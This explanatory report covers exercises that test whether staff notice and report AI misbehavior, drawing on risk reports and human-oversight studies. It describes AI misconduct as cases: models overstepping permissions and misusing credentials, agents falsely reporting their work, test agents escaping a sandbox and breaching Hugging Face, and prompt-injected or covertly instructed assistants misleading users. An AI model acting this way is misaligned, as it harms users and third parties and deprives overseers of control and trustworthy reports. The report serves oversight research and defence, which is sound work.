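# Designing exercises that test whether people notice and report anomalous AI behavior

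## What these exercises test, and why organisations need them

Many organisations that use AI assistants, or AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, rely on their staff as a safeguard. They assume that if the system does something wrong, somebody will notice and tell a person who can restrict it or switch it off. An exercise can test that assumption by staging a case of AI misbehavior, on paper or in a working system, and recording who notices, who reports it, and how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff imitation scam emails, tests people in a similar way. Few organisations have published exercises of this kind for AI, so much of the design has to come from related fields.

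Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 explains why the company thinks the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisations that use it. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the first version, dated February 11, 2026. One list of safeguards in the report begins with employees, who routinely report surprising or concerning behavior through a thumbs-down button in the app and through internal feedback channels. Among the limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that it put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable employees' reports are, and that it is not confident that every important category of problem in internal use would come to its attention.

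Anthropic's argument relies on these reports. One of the eight dangers it considers is a few well-chosen acts of sabotage against safety research. It expects informal monitoring by users to be especially effective against this danger, because researchers mostly work with the model interactively and can see the commands it runs. It adds that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, since one discovery would set off a search for the others. That seems reasonable, provided the discovery reaches someone who will start the search. Anthropic did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers did not intend.

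Later in February, Anthropic published a broader assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), which again includes informal monitoring by staff among the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, of August 31, 2026, lists expanding automated monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use among its measures. Wider automated coverage may well catch more misbehavior, but it doesn't measure how often an employee who sees something odd will report it.

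### What counts as anomalous AI behavior

Anomalous AI behavior is anything an AI system says or does that departs from what its users or operators asked for or would accept. The simplest case is a wrong answer, such as giving the notice period in a contract as 30 days when it is 60. An AI system can also take actions nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has, very rarely, tried to force its own changes into the main copy of a code base, or used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. A system can also misreport what it did, for instance by stating that it ran all the tests on a program when it ran none.

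The definition does not depend on the cause of the behavior. A bug, an honest error, an outside attacker and a hidden aim can all produce the same odd line in a log, and the employee who sees it can rarely tell which one did. Staff need only recognise that something looks wrong and report it. Anomalous behavior planted by the organisers of an exercise is called a seeded anomaly.

### The chain from exposure to containment

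Between the misbehavior and the moment somebody stops it lie six links.

| Link | What happens | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The anomaly appears in front of a person | Nobody opens the file or log that contains it |
| Noticing | The person sees that something is wrong | The person skims the output and accepts it |
| Report | The person sends a message to a channel meant to receive it | The person quietly corrects the output and moves on |
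| Triage | Whoever receives the report judges how serious it is | The recipient takes it for a known bug |
| Escalation | Someone passes the report to a person with authority to restrict or stop the system | Nobody on shift knows who that person is |
| Containment | The person with authority restricts or stops the system | The shutdown covers only part of the system |

Each link can fail while the others hold, and Anthropic's account of its own practice shows weak points at several of them. Most users of its coding tool let it make code changes and run simple commands without asking, which reduces exposure. The tool usually asks users to approve less familiar commands, but they appear to be poor at noticing malicious commands when simple attempts are made to make them look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because users almost never find anything malicious and so grow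 less careful. At triage, staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it means that a single strange report may not be investigated.

Organisers need to measure each link separately. For one person who meets an anomaly, the chance that it ends in containment is the chance that they notice it, multiplied by the chance that they report it once they have noticed, and so on for each later link. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links after exposure works 80 percent of the time. The whole chain then works 0.8⁵ of the time, or about one time in three. An organiser who records only the overall rate cannot tell whether to train the users, simplify the reporting channel or give the night shift more authority.

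The early steps, noticing and reporting, can succeed even if some people miss the anomaly, but the later steps often lack that backup. If ten people meet the same anomaly and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A modest reporting rate can therefore be enough for a fault that many people see. However, all of those reports may go to one on-call engineer, and a single bad judgment at triage would then leave the fault unaddressed.

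### Delays in a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff handled the incident, and the dates that follow come from OpenAI's own technical report.

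According to OpenAI's reconstruction, on May 12 an agent left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own. By May 26 some were exploiting a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Yet on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Reporting, triage or escalation had failed somewhere between that team and those leaders.

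A second opportunity came on June 27, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test. They also saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. With hindsight this was the wrong decision, but an understandable one, because signs of hacking may look normal during a hacking test. The responders understood much of what was happening but underestimated how serious it was.

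Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked the package store out of service. Responders investigated the next day, found that somebody had gained administrator-level control, took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. The hacking tests resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The responders had dealt with the damaged software but had not stopped the agents' behavior.

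Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised another alert inside OpenAI, which at first had no visible connection to Hugging Face. Responders found the connection on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and it had also come across the address of OpenAI's package store in its investigation. By then 55 days had passed since the internal team's first observation, 23 since the on-call staff let the test continue, and nine since the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems.

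OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is adding an escalation protocol for misaligned behavior detected by employees or monitors, which sets out who may decide to pause or end the activity. Under its new alert system, the teams on call should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An exercise can show in advance whether a tired engineer will really halt an expensive experiment under that rule.

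Some laws set deadlines for notifying outsiders of a breach. This step comes after the six links in the chain and depends on them, because managers cannot disclose a breach that nobody has reported to them. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection on July 20, the day its responders found it, and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Nearly all of the delay had occurred earlier in the chain.

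### Testing people, and testing models and monitors

Developers already test their models for misbehavior, and some test the automated monitors that watch them. A model evaluation measures how the AI system behaves, while a monitor test feeds examples of misbehavior to the monitoring software and counts how many it flags. Neither tests staff. Anthropic ran a monitor test on an AI supervisor that, for over 90 percent of its employees, checks at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands in its coding tool. The supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial cases of subtle attack, and 98 to 100 percent on two smaller sets of transcripts from outside researchers. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one component of the defences. Employees' reports, the human part of those defences, received a "modest effort".

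Organisations that use automated monitors still rely on people in the chain. Anthropic's supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other AI tools filtered and summarised them, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The company did not test this path from end to end. At OpenAI, monitoring tools produced the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19, and each outcome depended on how the responders interpreted them. An automated alert in effect enters the chain at triage, so even an organisation with excellent monitors needs to know how its staff perform from triage onward.

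In an exercise that tests staff, the organisers choose the AI system's misbehavior and observe how people respond, so the results don't show how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use. The organisers also have to decide what to do about monitoring software, because if it blocks a seeded anomaly before anybody sees it, the exercise can't show whether staff would have noticed or reported it.

### Tabletop exercises and live drills

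A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a fictional incident unfolds. At set moments, a facilitator gives them an inject, which is a new piece of information such as a log extract or a worried call from another company. The alert of June 27 would make a good inject. A test that is supposed to involve hacking has set off an alarm about hacking, and the engineer on call must say whether to stop the test and whom to wake. These discussions cost little, deceive nobody and can quickly reveal confusion over triage, escalation and containment. They are nearly useless for testing whether people notice anomalies, because the facilitator has already pointed out the anomaly. Participants may also describe a more diligent response than they would give on a busy afternoon.

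In a live drill, people meet a seeded anomaly during their real work or a realistic simulation of it. A small control team knows about the drill, watches it and can stop it. In a debrief afterwards, the organisers tell participants what they staged and why. The method can cover all six links, from whether anyone looks at the faulty output to whether the stop button works. One proposed form, the reliance drill, worsens an AI system's output to see whether users still follow it. Live drills are harder to run safely than discussions, and they usually involve some deception of staff, which needs its own justification. Their main advantage is that the organisers know what they planted and who met it, so they can count the people who looked at the anomaly and saw nothing wrong. An ordinary log of reports doesn't include those people.

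## How often people notice when an AI system goes wrong

Laboratory studies give organisers a rough idea of what to expect from a live drill. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people checking an AI system's work usually caught between a quarter and three quarters of its errors, depending on the task and on what the screen showed them. Far fewer people noticed when the assistant was trying to mislead them. The researchers planted most of these errors.

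### Silent defects in code

Programming suits this research because testers can determine whether code is correct. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed, in an order that varied between participants. The solution with a silent defect violated a task requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting the code. The visibly failing solution did not pass those checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

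In one task, the program had to calculate each member's balance from their charges and refunds. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero.

One participant never engaged with the last silent defect, which left 71 defects to analyse. People found and fixed 28 of these (39 percent): 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and one person who had unexpectedly failed a task began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly. The first-round rate of 28 percent is therefore probably the better guide to a first live drill, where participants won't have had such feedback. The rate in a live drill may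 still differ, because people in a laboratory know they are being studied and may be more careful. However, another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve much effort.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Round one (36 attempts) | Round two (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 |
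| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People rarely skipped checking, but in 23 of the 71 attempts their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the same agent to review its own code. In five more, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. The number of people who did some extra checking hardly changed in round two, so the improvement came from better-targeted checks and better reading of the results. Activity logs can therefore be misleading as a measure of noticing, because an employee who opened the file and ran a test may still have learned nothing about the fault.

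Participants were also confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79 percent). Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects participants fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants noticeably less confident in the second round.

The overall rate was 39 percent, but rates differed widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people caught the refund defect, but only one of 12 caught a defect in a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. The researchers had not expected this spread from their pilot. Average confidence, however, stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 on all six tasks. A different set of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20 or 60 percent, so 39 percent would be a poor pass mark for staff.

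### Alertness after a visible failure

Overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after they had watched the agent fail. They fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40 percent of those that came after it. Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to make them less alert again, although they call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

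That caution is warranted because the 11 attempts came from only six people. Even if each attempt counts as an independent trial, which overstates the precision, the data are compatible with a true rate of 29 to 71 percent in the first group and almost zero to 41 percent in the second. The counts also don't quite add up, since 12 and one make 13 but 40 percent of 35 is 14. One more catch in the smaller group would have doubled its rate.

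The comparison is harder still because only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, and the groups therefore faced partly different defects. The gap remained statistically significant (p = .020) after the researchers adjusted for how often people solved each task, but each task's average comes from only 11 or 12 attempts.

The detection rate fell to 9 percent, well below the rate of about 39 percent before the visible failure. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to that earlier level. A success after a failure may leave people more trusting than they were at the start, but harder tasks or bad luck seem at least as likely to explain the drop. As a simple precaution, an organiser can record what each participant encountered shortly before the seeded anomaly, because someone whose assistant crashed that morning may be unusually alert.

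### Overseeing agents at work

Many AI agents ask a person to approve an action before carrying it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make these decisions. Its 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. In a typical case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, misled by instructions hidden in a document, copied the raw invoice data into a report and then asked permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both looked fine.

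With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. The prompt showed neither the user's restriction nor the file's history, so these approvals don't prove carelessness. Adding the exact details of the action reduced unsafe approvals to 52. A third group also saw the restriction and a complete log of the agent's steps, which gave them all the information they needed, but they still approved 39. The display with the fewest unsafe approvals, 29, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do. The difference between this display and the plain log could be due to chance.

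Better displays slowed people down. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the best display. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 110 of 120 to 103. Even with the best display, people let through about one unsafe request in four. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, but such requests are much rarer in ordinary work, which probably makes them harder to catch.

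A person who approves an AI system's overstep may still have noticed it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of 238 oversteps (40 percent). Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many of them surely noticed that nobody had requested the phone call and were glad of it. If an exercise includes a helpful overstep like this, its organiser will have trouble telling whether people who approved it accepted it or failed to notice it.

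*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used errors that a web-browsing agent made on its own, rather than planted ones. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, users asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three users noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. The user read the log and believed it.

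The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65 percent when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Perhaps more usefully, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a summary of the plan tends to hide the error.

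For the third study, the researchers built an improved display, which helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. The averages in the paper imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a browser agent live often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. This caution gave them some protection. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and they became less aware of manipulative designs on the websites.

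### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have spent longer studying a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest medical experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

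Chatbots raise the same concern, and a 2025 randomised trial suggests that some training in AI does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

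Physicians given only sound advice scored 85 percent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, and it was 18 points for the choice of the leading diagnosis. The harm in the flawed cases alone may well have been larger, since the second group's average includes cases with sound advice. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the others may have avoided the errors only because they didn't see the advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

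Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked at natural errors instead. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. The system led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician who had answered correctly saw a wrong answer from the system, and in 31 of these (65 percent) the physician kept the right answer.

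Physicians who judged that no citation supported the system's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so part of this gap may reflect physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing and were more willing to see support for it in the sources. Still, a false statement planted in a drill will probably be much harder to catch if it has a plausible citation beside it.

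### Assistants that mislead on purpose

People can usually find an error in code or a diagnosis if they check the right thing. Covert steering is harder to spot, because each piece of advice can sound reasonable. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants. One was neutral, and the other two had hidden instructions to push the user towards a harmful option. Participants rated their options before and after the conversation.

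In financial decisions, people with a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of cases. With the neutral assistant, the rate was either 28 or 36 percent (the paper gives both figures). In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the rates were about 42 percent with a manipulative assistant and 13 percent with the neutral one. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

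The researchers did not ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some people raised the possibility in their feedback. Among those making financial decisions, 13 percent raised it with one manipulative assistant and 29 percent with the other. For emotional decisions, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. These unprompted comments are more like an employee's report than answers to a yes-or-no question would be. But more people probably had doubts than mentioned them, and they had little reason to look for trickery.

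A larger experiment found even less suspicion. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work through scenarios in which an attacker had turned an AI agent against its user. The nine scenarios covered everyday matters and professional work, including healthcare and software development. Only 8.6 percent of participants perceived the deception. An organisation that drills for this kind of attack should be prepared for almost nobody to notice, and should decide beforehand how it would respond.

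### What predicts noticing

Skill in the task helps people catch an AI system's errors. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend fits the mammography results, where experience reduced the effect of bad advice without removing it. However, expertise does not reliably protect people from deception. Li and colleagues found that experts in a field were more susceptible in some scenarios.

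Time spent on a defect is another good predictor of whether people fix it. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that a slower review catches more. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Measures of eye movement and heart activity did not reliably distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed.

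Visible cues strongly affect how people respond to problems. Participants readily recognised a fault when the checks failed, and a clear statement of consequences seems to help people refuse unsafe requests. But a passing test or a plausible citation can falsely reassure them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that agent-written code is correct. An exercise whose seeded anomaly passes every automatic check will therefore measure something quite different from one whose anomaly sets off a warning.

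In both the coding and web-browsing studies, confidence was a poor guide to whether people had noticed a problem. In the coding study, people who had used AI agents more were also no better at fixing silent defects. But the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their own checking, on average, almost a full point higher out of five on the one they caught. It may therefore be worth asking in a debrief how thoroughly someone checked a particular piece of work compared with their usual habits. The answers would be a poor way to rank employees, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others.

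Nearly all of these studies measured detection or correction, and few measured reporting. A participant who spotted the refund defect repaired it and moved on. In an organisation, that would have fixed one file and left everyone else using the same agent exposed to the same defect. Some people who notice a fault will also not tell anyone about it.

If 28 percent of staff notice an anomaly, as in the first round of the coding study, and half of those report it, then 14 percent of staff report it. In a group of ten people acting independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 78 percent. If only 8 percent notice, as with the defect in the timetable program, that chance drops to about 34 percent.

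## Why people who notice may not report

Someone who notices that an AI system has gone wrong can report it, fix the output, mention it to a colleague or do nothing. Few researchers have measured how often staff do each of these, so most of the evidence comes from research on phishing and hospitals.

Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, watched 14 employees of a European university for an hour each at their own desks. Near the end, each received a fake email in the name of a professor they worked with. Four people clicked the link, and none of them told anyone. Seven of the other ten reported the email to the IT department. That rate is probably high, since their employer regularly sent simulated phishing and they knew a researcher was watching them. In interviews, staff described other ways of handling a suspicious email, such as deleting it,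 asking the supposed sender whether it was real, or posting it in their group's chat. An exercise that counts only reports would not distinguish these responses from doing nothing.

### Doubt that it is worth reporting

People often notice that something is wrong without thinking of it as an incident. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about faults in electronic medical records, about 70 percent of reliability and security incidents went through formal channels, such as the IT department, compared with 37 percent of patient identification errors and 30 percent of usability problems. Mixing up two patients can be as dangerous as an outage, so seriousness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. An outage is plainly a system failure, but a confusing screen may seem like part of the job. Most AI anomalies will probably look more like the confusing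 screen, because the assistant keeps running but produces wrong output.

Hospitals have a similar problem with near misses, which are errors that somebody catches before they cause harm. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses and found that they had a limited sense of what counted as a near miss and were confused about the reporting system. An employee who corrects an AI system's mistake before sending a document has also had a near miss, and may think there is nothing left to report.

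Very obvious faults can also go unreported. For *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues interviewed 49 university employees who had reported suspicious emails, and asked them to rank four phishing emails by how likely they were to report them. The email they ranked highest was a convincing one aimed at their own university. Many said they would not bother to report obvious phishing. The study provides little evidence about people who never report, because it interviewed only people who had. Still, an organiser who plants an absurd error so that everybody notices it may get few reports, because staff assume it will fool nobody.

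Other people say nothing because they are unsure. Jayatilaka, Beu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs*, point out that employees may correctly identify a phishing email but lack the confidence to report it. More training in detection would not help them much. The name of a reporting channel can add to the doubt. Staff in Distler's study thought that an address like "report-a-phish" implied they should be certain.

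### The belief that someone else will report

The bystander effect is people's tendency to act less readily in an emergency when others are present. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. According to a textbook on the website of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters released smoke through a wall vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. According to *Bystander Apathy*, 75 percent of the people who were alone reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38 percent of groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 percent of participants reported it.

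If three people had each kept a 75 percent chance of reporting and acted independently, at least one would have reported in 98 percent of groups. The observed rate was 38 percent, which is what we would expect from three people acting independently if each had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting. Estimates that assume people act independently, such as a 78 percent chance of at least one report from ten people, may therefore be far too high when staff know that others have seen the same output.

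Two common explanations are that each person may read the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or may feel less responsible because somebody else could act. A second experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), helps to separate them. Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure, believing either that they alone could hear it or that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Those who believed others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report, although they couldn't see anyone looking calm. Personality and background generally did not predict who helped, which suggests that organisers should pay more attention to how work is arranged than to finding unusually vigilant staff. Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of bystander experiments in 2011 and found that the effect of other bystanders was weaker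 in dangerous emergencies, which an odd paragraph from an AI assistant rarely resembles.

Colleagues can discourage or encourage reporting. One of Burda and colleagues' interviewees asked co-workers whether they had received the same email, and they often answered "Throw it away". In Distler's study, a participant asked the others in the office about the email, reported it and got a round of applause. When an AI agent posts its results to a channel with 40 members, many people could report an anomaly, but possibly none of them feels responsible for checking the results.

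### Deference to authority

For *An Experimental Study Of Nurse-physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger telephone hospital nurses and say he was a doctor. He asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and promised to sign for it later. The drug was fictitious and not on the approved list, and its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Still, 21 of 22 nurses were ready to give it.

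About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The rest never noticed it. The nurses who noticed needed permission to object, while the others needed a better check, but a record of who prepared the drug would not show which nurses were in which group.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried to replicate Hofling's study and found far less obedience. They used a drug and the name of a real physician that the nurses already knew. According to Simply Psychology, the researchers thought the nurses could justify refusing more easily because they knew what an overdose would do. Staff who check AI output outside their own field may be closer to Hofling's nurses, with a suspicion but no argument to support it. This is an inference, since both studies measured obedience to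 an order, not silence about a fault. The inference fits what happened at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a hacking test and the test continued.

According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 nurses and 21 nursing students and compared their written answers with real behavior. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug. Answers in a tabletop exercise may be just as reassuring and also fail to predict what people would actually do.

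### Fear of blame

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate them for raising mistakes and doubts. The idea owes much to a surprising result that Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, published in 1996. She expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Medical investigators looked for errors in eight units for six months, using patient charts, daily visits and confidential staff reports. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that the recorded error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were higher in units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly (a correlation of .74).

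Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated strongly with the manager's coaching (.79), while errors that also appeared in the charts had a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant (.31). A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake and said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed.

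When reports of AI faults double, the system may have become worse, or staff may have become more willing to speak up, which would be good news. A live drill removes much of this ambiguity. If staff report a larger share of equally difficult seeded anomalies than they did last year, a worse AI system can't be the reason.

A UK survey of 2,400 executives and employees by Writer, a company that sells AI software, provides some direct evidence that people fear reporting AI problems. Twenty-eight percent of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior because they feared retaliation. Yet 90 percent of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. A vendor's survey of feelings is weak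 evidence about what people do, but the gap between the executives' and employees' answers is large.

Reporting a problem can also get the person who reports it into trouble. More than half of employees have avoided revealing that they used AI, and 56 percent have made mistakes at work because of it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. Fortune (2026) reports that 78 percent of executives want to discipline the use of unapproved AI tools, while 34 percent of workers don't know which tools their employer has approved. An employee who finds a serious fault in a chatbot they may not be allowed to use therefore has a good reason not to report it.

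People who have already acted on bad output may be especially reluctant to report it. One participant who clicked the link in Distler's study considered reporting the email but thought it would look "a bit guilty". In a 15-month experiment at a large company, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that only 6 percent of staff who fell for a simulated attack reported it immediately, though many of the others may never have realised what had happened. However, a survey in *Why do users not report spear phishing emails?* (Kwak, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that people who expected more negative outcomes from reporting were more likely to say they would report. Perhaps people who take the threat seriously expect reporting to cause trouble but are willing to accept that.

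### Effort, missing channels and no reply

A simple reporting button helps, but not always. At the industrial company studied in *When technology is not enough* (2025), all the staff interviewed found the button for reporting phishing very easy to use, and they typically used it when they were confident that an email was phishing. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, however, several radiologists said it was difficult to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, even with a button on the screen, because those colleagues lacked time and incentive. The difference may be that staff only occasionally need to report a phishing email, while the radiologists' button was for recording whether they agreed with the AI system's results, which could come up with every scan.

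Some people do not know where to send a report. One of Distler's participants had taken a suspicious email to an administrator, who said it was not their responsibility, and the participant gave up. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, tested 109 people working in Romanian healthcare on who must do what after an AI error. The average score was 11.6 out of 20. People with higher scores were more confident that they could explain, document and report such an error (correlation 0.49). The survey cannot show that knowledge produced the confidence, or that confident people report more.

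People may not report a problem if earlier reports went unanswered. A physician in the Swiss survey said they had reported a problem to both the incident reporting system and technical support, but got no response and saw no improvement. Sometimes nobody investigates a report. When researchers at Drexel University reported phishing sites to companies, nearly 30 percent of the sites never received a visit from an investigator and only 3 percent were blocked, according to EXEL Magazine.

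Replying to people who report may encourage them to report again. In *Phishing in Organizations*, staff whom the company thanked for correct reports later reported more emails than others did. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the thanks, because only people who had spotted a malicious email could receive them, while the other group included people who had reported only harmless ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that material rewards did not increase reporting.

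These findings suggest putting a button in the assistant's window, labelled something like "ask someone to check this". Distler recommends presenting the channel as a checking service, where false reports are not a problem. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports of AI incidents in healthcare include the software version, the input, the output and what the user did next. Busy staff are unlikely to type all that, so the button should attach whatever information the software already has. A named person should reply, and staff need a telephone number for urgent cases. For people who fear blame, a confidential channel is often more practical than an anonymous one, because the recipient can still ask them questions.

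### Building the causes into an exercise

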